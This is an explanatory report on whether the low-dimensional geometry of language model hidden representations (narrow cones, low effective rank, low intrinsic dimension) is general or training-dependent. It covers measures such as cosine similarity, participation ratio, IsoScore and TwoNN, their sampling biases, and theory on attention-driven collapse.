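# Whether the low-dimensional geometry of language model representations is general or depends on training

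## What hidden representations are and what the question asks

A language model is a neural network that estimates which token comes next in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or single character. At each stage of its computation, the model produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden representation or hidden state. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin of a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, usually hundreds or thousands. In many widely used models, these vectors point in similar directions, vary mainly along a few directions, or lie close to a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of every model of the usual design or depends on a model's size, training text and training method.

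### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and its decoder-only form generates text from left to right. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, in a web browser. In one of its examples, the fragment "Data visualization empowers" splits into four tokens, "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Each token in the vocabulary has a row in a learned table called the embedding matrix. The model looks up the token's row and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the text. The resulting vector has a fixed number of coordinates, called the hidden width (d). The hidden width is 768 in GPT-2 small, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds in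 small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for both. For the token "em", attention multiplies its vector by one learned matrix to produce a query, and multiplies the vectors of "Data", "visualization" and "em" itself by another to produce keys. The token "powers" plays no part because it comes later in the text. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the three vectors after they have been multiplied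 by further learned matrices. Each layer runs several of these attention calculations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their outputs. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector into a longer one, typically four times the hidden width, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result back down to d coordinates.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. A skip connection carries the old vector past each part and adds the output to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update for layer ℓ in one line:

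$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

A hidden representation is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It affects the geometry because a vector that one layer adds to every token's representation stays there until a later layer cancels it. If we count the input as layer 0, GPT-2 small produces 13 hidden representations for each token, or 52 for the four-token fragment.

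Modern transformers normalise the vector before each part of the network. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Geometrically, as Ferrando and colleagues describe, the subtraction projects the vector onto a hyperplane and the division places it on a sphere of radius √d. Llama 2 and other newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that leaves out the subtraction. With either version, the next part of the network receives nearly all the information about the vector's direction but little about its length, which is a good reason to measure angles. Layer normalisation differs from centring, in which researchers analysing a model subtract the mean vector of many tokens to remove their common offset. Because layer normalisation works on each vector separately, it can leave that offset in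 place.

After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L))$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, LN is the normalisation and $h_L$ is the hidden representation of the latest token, "powers". Settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, act only after this multiplication. They can change which token the model picks, but not the hidden representations that led to the scores.

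### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

The hidden width, which designers choose before training, limits how many independent directions the vectors can use, but the vectors may use far fewer. Elhage and colleagues computed the principal directions of token embeddings, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. In wide models, a relatively small fraction of these directions accounted for most of the variation. The researchers interpreted the rest as free space where later layers could store information. In the simplified transformers they analysed, rotating the whole space along with every matrix that acts on it leaves the output unchanged. The unused directions therefore need not line up with the coordinate axes, so every coordinate can vary even when the vectors use few directions.

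Researchers can mean at least three things when they call such a cloud low-dimensional, and they often use the word "collapse" for any of them.

One shape that representations can form is a narrow cone, where the vectors point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vectors spread evenly over all directions are isotropic, and vectors that favour some directions are anisotropic. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found narrow cones in three trained models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity close to 1. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*,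 call the concentration of pairwise similarities near 1 "embedding condensation". The averages in the two papers are not interchangeable, because Ethayarajh compared words from different contexts and Liu and colleagues compared tokens of the same input text.

A cloud can also have low effective rank, which means a few principal directions hold most of its variance. Effective rank is a soft count of those directions. It equals 10 if ten directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, and it falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates in one of the ten.

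Intrinsic dimension allows for curvature. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of dimensions needed to describe the surface on which the data lie with minimal loss of information. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, explain the idea with phrases made of a determiner, a noun and a verb. A modest vocabulary yields a very large number of such phrases, but specifying one takes only three choices.

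The three properties can come apart completely, as some idealised clouds in a space of 768 dimensions make plain.

| Shape of the cloud | Average cosine similarity | Effective rank, after centring | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round ball far from the origin | near 1 | near 768 | 768 |
| A flat disc centred on the origin | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A thin closed curve that winds evenly around the origin through all directions | near 0 | near 768 | 1 |

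Real models can resemble the last row. Lee and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and the Pythia models, a family with public weights and training checkpoints. They took the hidden representation of each text's last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text, and averaged their results over layers. Intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten regardless of the hidden width. The number of principal directions needed to cover 99% of the variance was on the order of a thousand and grew in proportion to the width. That count differs from effective rank because it includes many directions with very little variance, but it shows that two reasonable measures of "the dimension of the representations" can differ by a factor of about a hundred.

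Low-dimensional representations can still keep different inputs distinct, since even a curve can contain many well-separated points. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports preliminary measurements on 100 prompts, each with a set of different continuations. With depth, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two continuations grew while intrinsic dimension fell, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The distance was Euclidean, so part of the growth could come from vectors getting longer as layers add to them.

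All of these measures describe vectors that a model computes anew for each text. The model's weights, the learned numbers in its matrices, stay the same across texts and have their own geometry. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) put the "intrinsic dimension" of fine-tuning at about 200 trainable parameters for one model on one paraphrase task, but this dimension concerns weights, not representations. The unembedding matrix is easier to confuse with representations because its entries are weights, but its vector for each vocabulary token has the same d coordinates as a hidden representation. A low effective rank in that matrix does not establish a low effective rank in the hidden representations it acts on.

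### Where the geometry could come from

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, asked whether anisotropy is a fundamental property of transformers or a consequence of pretraining, and they named data, architecture and training procedure as possible causes. Model size should be considered too, since it is often the main advertised difference between models of the same family.

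If the transformer architecture causes the pattern, transformers should show it both with random weights and after training on any kind of data. Other architectures should lack it. Godey and colleagues followed this reasoning when they examined untrained transformer blocks, models that read characters or bytes, and models of speech and images. Ethayarajh also found narrow cones in ELMo, which uses a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one step at a time. This is evidence against the transformer alone being responsible.

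The training objective is the quantity that training minimises, usually cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that came next. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the objective. If two runs share their architecture, data and size, differ only in objective or optimiser, and end with different geometry, then whichever differed is the likely source of the difference. Liu and colleagues added a term to the objective that penalises small angles between token vectors, and the vectors spread out. This result proves that the objective can alter a narrow cone, but not that the ordinary objective produced it.

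The measured geometry can depend on both the text a model learns from and the text researchers use to measure it. Lee and colleagues generated sentences from 12 word categories of 50 words each, then tied neighbouring categories together so that a sentence involved 12, 6, 4 or 3 independent choices. In the same trained models, sentences with more independent choices produced representations with a higher intrinsic dimension. Representations measured on a narrow set of prompts can therefore look low-dimensional because the prompts vary in only a few ways. To isolate the effect of the training text, researchers would train otherwise identical models on different corpora and measure them all on the same sentences.

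Good evidence that model size affects geometry would be a steady change in geometry across models that differ only in size. But "size" may mean hidden width, the number of layers or the width of the feed-forward part, and these could have different effects. Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-like models that differed only in feed-forward width, a tighter comparison than most released families allow. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing geometric measures only across models with matched training settings. By that standard, we can infer almost nothing about the cause of a difference between two released models from different companies.

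The sources can also work together. According to Godey and colleagues, training favours sharp attention, in which a few tokens receive most of the weight. Queries and keys then drift along shared directions, which makes the attention scores larger. A cone formed this way would need both the attention mechanism and training, so there would be no clear answer to which of the two caused it.

### Why the question needs untrained baselines

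A trained model's representations reflect both its architecture and its training. Ethayarajh found more anisotropy in the upper layers of trained models than in their input layers, and suggested that it was inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it. This comparison could not show whether the same networks would have looked similar with random weights.

Liu and colleagues followed OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, from its random starting weights to the end of pretraining. At each checkpoint they computed the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine similarity. The correlation was strongly positive at the start, so vectors grew more alike with depth before the model had learned anything. It fell during training and ended below zero, so training reversed the trend in this model. Similarity can rise consistently with depth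 and still stay well below 1, so the initial correlation does not by itself show that the untrained model's vectors lie in a narrow cone.

A pattern can persist through training while its cause changes. In the Pythia checkpoints, Lee and colleagues found that sentences with more independent choices gave a higher intrinsic dimension throughout training. They also shuffled the words, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. At the start of training, the difference appeared in the shuffled text too, so the untrained network was responding to surface variety. By the end, the difference had shrunk greatly in shuffled text but remained in coherent sentences. They attributed the later pattern to learned features of meaning, a change of cause that coherent sentences alone would not have revealed.

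Even an untrained model reflects its designers' choices, because they choose the distribution from which its random starting weights are drawn. Godey and colleagues suspected that BERT's distribution might explain some of the anisotropy they saw in its untrained queries and keys. Comparing checkpoints from one training run shows how the model changed from start to end, but it can't separate the effect of the data from that of the optimiser, because the training setup stays fixed throughout the run. Separating them requires training models from scratch and changing one condition at a time.

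### Why interpretability research depends on the answer

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network computes its outputs, and they often start with models small enough to study closely. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, hoping to find patterns that would apply to far larger models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 for their teaching tool partly because its architecture resembles that of later models.

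A shared architecture is a good reason to expect two models to share the geometry that the architecture causes, but a weaker reason to expect them to share geometry that depends on width, training text or optimiser. For example, researchers might use GPT-2 to tune a method that subtracts a common offset before comparing vectors, or one that searches for meaningful features only among the few directions with the most variance. The same method could discard useful information in a wider model with a different training history. If that model's weights are open, researchers can measure its geometry and adjust the method, but if a company keeps the weights private, outside researchers have to rely on the model's resemblance to those they can measure.

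## How dimension and isotropy are measured

To measure the geometry of a layer, researchers run the model on some text, keep the hidden representations of N tokens, and stack them into a table with N rows and d columns. A measure of dimension or isotropy turns this table into one number. The number depends on both the formula and how the researchers built the table, so two papers can report different geometry for the same model without either being wrong.

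### Cosine similarity and the common offset

The usual test for a narrow cone is the cosine similarity of two hidden representations, averaged over all pairs:

$$A = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

A million tokens form about half a trillion pairs, so researchers often settle for a random sample of pairs. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a shortcut. If $\hat h_i$ is the vector $h_i$ scaled to length 1, the average becomes

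$$A = \frac{\lVert\sum_i \hat h_i\rVert^2 - N}{N(N-1)}$$

and one pass through the table is enough. For large N, this is the squared length of the average unit vector. It is near 1 if almost all the vectors point the same way and near 0 if they cancel out. But vectors can cancel out without being evenly spread, for example if they form two tight bunches that point in opposite directions.

A common offset is enough to produce a high average. Write each representation as $h = m + e$, where m is the mean vector and e is the token's own deviation from it, with mean zero and mean squared length s². The dot product of two unrelated tokens is

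$$(m+e)\cdot(m+e') = \lVert m\rVert^2 + m\cdot e + m\cdot e' + e\cdot e'$$

The last three terms average to zero. The squared length of a representation averages ‖m‖² + s², and it varies little between tokens if the deviations spread over many directions. Therefore

$$A \approx \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + s^2}$$

An offset as long as the spread gives an average cosine similarity of 0.5, and offsets three and ten times as long give 0.9 and 0.99. Centring sets m to zero, which brings the average to about 0 for any value of s and removes the narrow cone. It shifts every vector by the same amount, so the distances between vectors and the shape of the cloud don't change. Offsets in real models can be large. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) computed the mean vector of GPT-2 on a Wikipedia corpus and found coordinates ranging from −32.36 to 198.19.

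Researchers who study the embedding or unembedding matrix often use a different test, based on a partition function. For a matrix W with one row $W_i$ per vocabulary token, and a direction c of length 1, they compute

$$Z(c)=\sum_i \exp(c\cdot W_i), \qquad I(W)=\frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}$$

where c runs over the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$. If the rows look the same from every direction, Z is constant and I(W) equals 1. Machina and Mercer note that cosine similarity tests only whether directions are uniform, while the partition function also tests distances. When they centred the unembedding matrices of the Pythia models, I(W) rose to nearly 1 for most of them, which they took as evidence of an isotropic cloud with a common offset.

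The ratio also depends on the scale of the matrix. If the rows form a round Gaussian cloud centered at an offset m from the origin, the ratio is about $e^{-\lVert m\rVert}$, or 0.74 for an offset of length 0.3. Doubling every entry of the matrix keeps all the angles the same but lowers the ratio to 0.55. Two models can therefore differ in I(W) only because one has larger weights.

### Counting the directions that hold the variance

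Other measures start from the covariance matrix of the centred representations. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, and researchers call the sorted list the spectrum. Dividing each variance by the total gives the shares $p_i$, which sum to 1. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals D. One more tiny eigenvalue would raise the exact rank of the matrix by 1 but would hardly change the participation ratio. The effective rank is a soft count too, based on entropy:

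$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose that a cloud has 100 principal directions, one of which holds 90% of the variance while the other 99 share the remaining 10% equally. Each small share is 0.1/99, or about 0.00101. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{0.9^2+99\times0.00101^2}=\frac{1}{0.8101}\approx1.23$$

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp(0.095+0.690)\approx2.19$$

The participation ratio squares each share, so the 99 small shares together add only 0.0001 to its denominator. In the entropy used to compute the effective rank, they add 0.690, while the dominant direction adds only 0.095. The participation ratio can never exceed the effective rank, and the gap between them widens when many weak directions accompany a few strong ones.

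"Effective rank" has two definitions in the literature. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that the original definition uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots brings large and small values closer together, so this version gives about 59 for the same cloud. This report always uses the version based on variance shares.

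α-ReQ summarises the spectrum by how fast it falls. If the i-th largest variance, $\lambda_i$, is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a plot of $\ln\lambda_i$ against $\ln i$ is a straight line with slope −α. α-ReQ is the exponent α, estimated by fitting a line to this plot. A flat spectrum has α = 0, and larger values mean that variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With 768 directions and an exact power law, the participation ratio is 768 at α = 0, about 32 at α = 1 and about 2.5 at α = 2. Real spectra are rarely straight throughout, so the result depends on which directions the fit includes. In the cloud with 100 directions, a least-squares line through all the points gives α ≈ 0.29, and leaving out the first direction gives exactly 0. Both values suggest a nearly even spread, even though one direction holds 90% of the variance.

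Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore, which runs from 0 for a line to 1 for a ball. They rotate the data onto its principal directions, list the d variances, and rescale the list as a vector of length √d. Its distance from the vector (1, …, 1), divided by the largest possible distance, is the isotropy defect δ. The score is

$$\mathrm{IsoScore}=\frac{\big(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\big)^2-d}{d(d-1)}$$

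The formula is simpler than it looks. The dot product of the rescaled list with (1, …, 1) is $\sqrt{d\cdot\mathrm{PR}}$, so the expression in the large brackets equals $\sqrt{d\cdot\mathrm{PR}}$ as well, and

$$\mathrm{IsoScore}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}$$

IsoScore is the participation ratio on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation of a result.

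| Measure | 90% in one direction, 10% over 99 | Variance equal in all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 91 | 99 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 59 | 100 |
| Effective rank from variance shares | 2.19 | 100 |
| Participation ratio | 1.23 | 100 |
| IsoScore | 0.002 | 1 |
| α, fitted to all directions | 0.29 | 0 |

These values are for centred data. Without centring, the offset m appears as an extra principal direction with a weight of about ‖m‖². For a round cloud in 768 dimensions whose offset is three times its spread, the offset accounts for about 90% of the total weight, and the participation ratio drops from 768 to 1.23. The same offset that places the vectors in a narrow cone can therefore also make uncentred data look low rank.

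### Intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours

Spectral measures count the straight directions needed to describe a cloud of points. Estimators of intrinsic dimension instead use how the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. On a curve, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a sheet, it quadruples the number, and on a $D$-dimensional surface, it multiplies the number by $2^D$.

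Schulte and Rügamer give the formulas for the two most common estimators. Let $T_i(x)$ be the distance from point x to its i-th nearest neighbour. The maximum-likelihood estimate at x, from k neighbours, is

$$\hat D_{\mathrm{MLE}}(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

and researchers combine the estimates from all the points into one average. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, needs only the closest two:

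$$\hat D_{\mathrm{TwoNN}}=\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln\frac{T_2(x_j)}{T_1(x_j)}\right]^{-1}$$

Gride, a newer variant common in work on language models, compares a point's distances to farther neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. The choice of neighbours sets the scale at which Gride measures the cloud's dimension.

A neighbour-based estimate of dimension can differ from a spectral one, as it does for points scattered at random around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Their horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/2, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 2. But a small piece of the circle is almost a straight line, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. The logarithm of that ratio averages 1, which gives a TwoNN dimension of 1. Both answers are right, because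 the circle spans a two-dimensional linear space but a single angle specifies any point on it.

Moving the circle three units off the plane, along a third axis, raises the average cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9 but leaves the centred participation ratio at 2 and the intrinsic dimension at 1.

If the points were evenly spaced instead of randomly placed, each point's first and second neighbours would be equally far away, the logarithm would be 0, and the formula would divide by zero. The estimators assume that points fall independently and with roughly constant density within each neighbourhood, which is hard to guarantee for tokens taken from running text.

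### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high cosine similarities in trained models. The cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it splits into separate contributions:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between token representations. They averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all of which had 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. Timkey and van Schijndel called such coordinates rogue dimensions. Their values are far from zero. In XLNet's last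 layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributed much more than 10%. Rogue dimensions are closely related to massive activations, which are extreme values that appear on particular tokens.

A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every cosine equally and leave the ranking of pairs intact. To test whether the rogue dimensions had only this effect, the researchers deleted the top coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the original ones. With one coordinate deleted, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original ones in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer, it took three deletions to reduce the figure to 23%. The rogue dimensions therefore determined which pairs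 looked similar as well as how similar pairs looked on average. Yet setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions.

Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, worked best as a remedy. It made cosine similarities agree better with human ratings of word similarity in every model, except in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone often helped too, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

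Timkey and van Schijndel found that the common offset in the trained models they studied lies almost exactly along one or a few of the model's own coordinate axes, and that the same coordinates vary enough to distort comparisons between tokens. They concluded that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates and is not a global property of the space. This is too strong a claim about the shape of the cloud of representations, because shape doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the average unit vector. If we rotated the space until one axis pointed along that vector, a single coordinate would account for nearly all of the average cosine in any model with a common offset. Machina and Mercer likewise note that outlier coordinates can depend on the choice of axes.

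### Why isotropy scores disagree

Rudman and colleagues tested IsoScore and four older scores on artificial clouds of points with known properties. By their criteria, a score should stay the same when the cloud's mean shifts, its covariance changes in scale, or the cloud rotates. It should fall steadily as one direction comes to dominate, and rise in proportion to the number of directions in use. The last test combined a ball of points with a line through it to check that a small subgroup doesn't determine the score.

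Average cosine similarity passed only one of the six tests, the rotation test. The partition score passed the dominance and mixed-cloud tests. A score based on the variance explained by the leading directions passed three, one based on intrinsic dimension passed four, and IsoScore passed all six.

The tests follow from Rudman and colleagues' definition, under which a distribution is isotropic if its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix. The mean does not affect whether a distribution meets this definition, so any score that depends on the mean fails by construction. Machina and Mercer instead define isotropy as a uniform distribution around the origin, which makes the mean essential. A researcher who wants to know whether vectors form a narrow cone needs a measure that is sensitive to the mean. Intrinsic dimension also does badly on the tests because it stays constant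 when a cloud of points is stretched in one direction, although a local count of dimensions should stay constant in that case. The results are good evidence that average cosine similarity does not measure how evenly variance is spread, but they do not show that it fails to detect an offset from the origin.

Real models confirm that the two properties can diverge. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured sentence vectors from 19 models. Four of them show the range:

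| Model | Average cosine similarity | Participation ratio, as a share of width | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.3% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.2% | 15% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 0.019 | 39.4% | 0.4% |

E5-large, a model trained to produce sentence vectors, looks more anisotropic than Qwen2.5-7B when measured by average cosine, but it uses a far larger share of its available directions when measured by participation ratio. This is probably because its vectors share a large common offset and their variance around that offset is well spread.

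GPT-2's value of 0.996 is also higher than the 0.885 that Timkey and van Schijndel found for single tokens. Parupudi averaged the token vectors over each sentence, which reduces the spread s but leaves the offset m in place, so the formula for A predicts a higher cosine similarity.

### Bias from sample size and high dimension

Even with a suitable formula, the estimate can be wrong because the sample is small. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate law for the participation ratio of a table with P inputs and Q coordinates, drawn at random from a much larger system whose true value is γ:

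$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The law assumes centred data, vectors of similar length and large values of all three quantities. Neuroscientists need both correction terms because they record only some of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers who study a language model can read every coordinate of a layer, so they need to correct only for the number of inputs. If the true participation ratio is 200, then 200 tokens give an estimate of about 100, 2,000 tokens give 182, and 20,000 give 198. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so they reduce the bias less than independent tokens would. IsoScore has the same bias because it is a rescaled participation ratio.

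The bias arises because the standard formula includes products that pair an input with itself. Chun and colleagues removed it by averaging only over products of different inputs and different coordinates. They report that their corrected estimate does not change with sample size, including on activations from a large language model.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each row of the table is a token's representation averaged over several contexts. The leftover variation between contexts adds roughly the same variance to every direction, which flattens the spectrum and raises the participation ratio. The size of this variation differed by a factor of 700 between training runs with different random seeds, so the error would not cancel when comparing runs. The proposed correction splits the contexts into two halves and computes the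 covariance between them, so that noise that is independent in the two halves averages out.

Neighbour-based estimators are less accurate in high dimensions. On a circle, which is one-dimensional, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 50 dimensions it is typically only 1.4% farther, and in 500 dimensions 0.14%, so small errors in the distances greatly change the estimate. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points at random from balls of known dimension and applied both estimators. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with the true dimension. Using a different number of neighbours did not solve the problem.

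Schulte and Rügamer argue that the shortfall is too inconsistent for researchers to compare one layer with another. A Lipschitz map, which never increases distances by more than some fixed factor, cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of a set. Transformer layers are Lipschitz if their inputs are bounded. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer applied Gride to the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimated dimension rose through the early layers. They concluded that the estimates do not follow the true intrinsic dimension even in relative terms.

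The argument is sound for dimension in its strict sense, which describes distances that shrink towards zero. But for a language model, this strict dimension is trivially zero at every layer, as Schulte and Rügamer also prove, because a finite vocabulary yields only a countable set of texts. The estimators instead measure the cloud of representations at the spacing of the sample. If the cloud is a ribbon so narrow that the sampled points seem to lie on a line, a layer that widens it would raise the estimate from 1 towards 2, although the ribbon was already two-dimensional. A rising estimate can therefore reflect a real change in the cloud at that scale, but it is not evidence that the layer created new degrees of freedom. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how variance spreads over linear directions, because the entropy of the spectrum rose and fell across layers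 much as the estimates did.

The choice of words in the sample can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares 10,000 text fragments ending in a noun with 10,000 ending in a preposition. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer, measured using Gride with the 64th and 128th neighbours. The noun sample contained more than 2,600 different final words, and the preposition sample about 43. With 25 final words in each group and 400 fragments per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

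Representations of the same word in different contexts tend to cluster. With 43 prepositions there are over 200 text fragments per word on average, so a point's 128 nearest neighbours can all come from fragments ending in the same word, and the estimate reflects how that word varies with context. With 2,600 nouns there are about four fragments per word, so nearly all the neighbours must come from fragments ending in other words. Osman and colleagues predicted that the switch from same-word to other-word neighbours would begin where the number of different final words equals N/k, with N fragments and neighbours up to the k-th. They confirmed this in eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the maximum-likelihood estimator showed the same switch in Qwen3-8B. Adding words lowered the estimate until their number reached N/k, then raised it until it levelled off.

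### What a comparable measurement must report

Researchers should name the layer they measured and state whether they took the vectors before or after the final normalisation, because "the last layer" can refer to either of these two very different sets of vectors. Machina and Mercer count the output of the normalisation as the last layer. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average vector length changed abruptly at this step, rising in Llama and Mistral and falling in Pythia.

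A description of the measurement should also specify which tokens were used. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens in the first position of their texts, but 0.623 between tokens elsewhere. Taking pairs from one text instead of several can also change the trend over layers. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last tokens of different prompts in Llama and found little change in cosine similarity over the layers, whereas earlier work that they cite found an increase between tokens of the same prompt. For a neighbour-based estimate, the description should also include the number of different final words.

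"Centred" needs a definition because Chun and colleagues also use the word for subtracting from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, as layer normalisation does. The two kinds of centring generally give different dimensions. Cosine similarity is best reported both with and without the offset, since the difference shows how much of the cone the offset explains.

Papers should report the number of independent texts alongside the sample size, and also k, the number of neighbours, if the method uses it. An easy way to check the sample size is to repeat the measurement on half the data. If the participation ratio drops noticeably, the full sample was probably too small as well.

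Finally, researchers should say how they rescaled the data. Scaling every vector to length 1 stops a few very long vectors from dominating the covariance. Standardising has a stronger effect because it gives every coordinate the same variance. If the 100 principal directions in the worked example were the model's own coordinates, standardising would raise the participation ratio from 1.23 to 100.

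## What theory predicts from the architecture, the loss and word frequencies

Theorists have looked to the attention mechanism, the training loss and the statistics of text to explain narrow cones and low rank. Their results concern different kinds of collapse, and several apply only to models much simpler than GPT-2.

### How attention makes tokens alike

An attention head averages the vectors it attends to, because its weights are positive and sum to 1. If those vectors are $m+e_j$, where m is a common offset and $e_j$ is the deviation of token j, the average for token i is

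$$\sum_j a_{ij}(m+e_j)=m+\sum_j a_{ij}e_j$$

Averaging in an attention head preserves the offset that token vectors share but partly cancels deviations that point in different directions. Two tokens with the same attention weights receive identical averages, which stay identical because the head multiplies every average by the same learned matrices.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, asked what happens in a stack of attention layers with no skip connections and no feed-forward parts. They arranged the vectors of one text in a table, one row per token, and subtracted from every row the single vector that fits all the rows best. The remainder R measures how much the tokens differ. After L layers with H heads each, it satisfies

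$$\lVert R_L\rVert\le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\lVert R_0\rVert^{3^L},\qquad c=\frac{4wH}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

where $d_{qk}$ is the number of coordinates in a query and w is an upper limit on the size of the weight matrices. If c is 1 and R starts at 0.5, the bound drops to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The exponent itself grows exponentially with depth, so Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential.

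Averaging with fixed weights would shrink R by a roughly constant factor in each layer. The rate is cubic instead because similar tokens also attend in similar ways. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all of a token's scores. Without those amounts, the scores are the sum of a part that is the same for every token and a part proportional to $R\,W\,R^\top$, which contains all the differences between tokens. Because R appears twice in this second part, it is much smaller than R when R is small, and all the tokens attend in nearly the same way. The layer multiplies these small differences in attention by R again, so the differences between its outputs are cubic in R.

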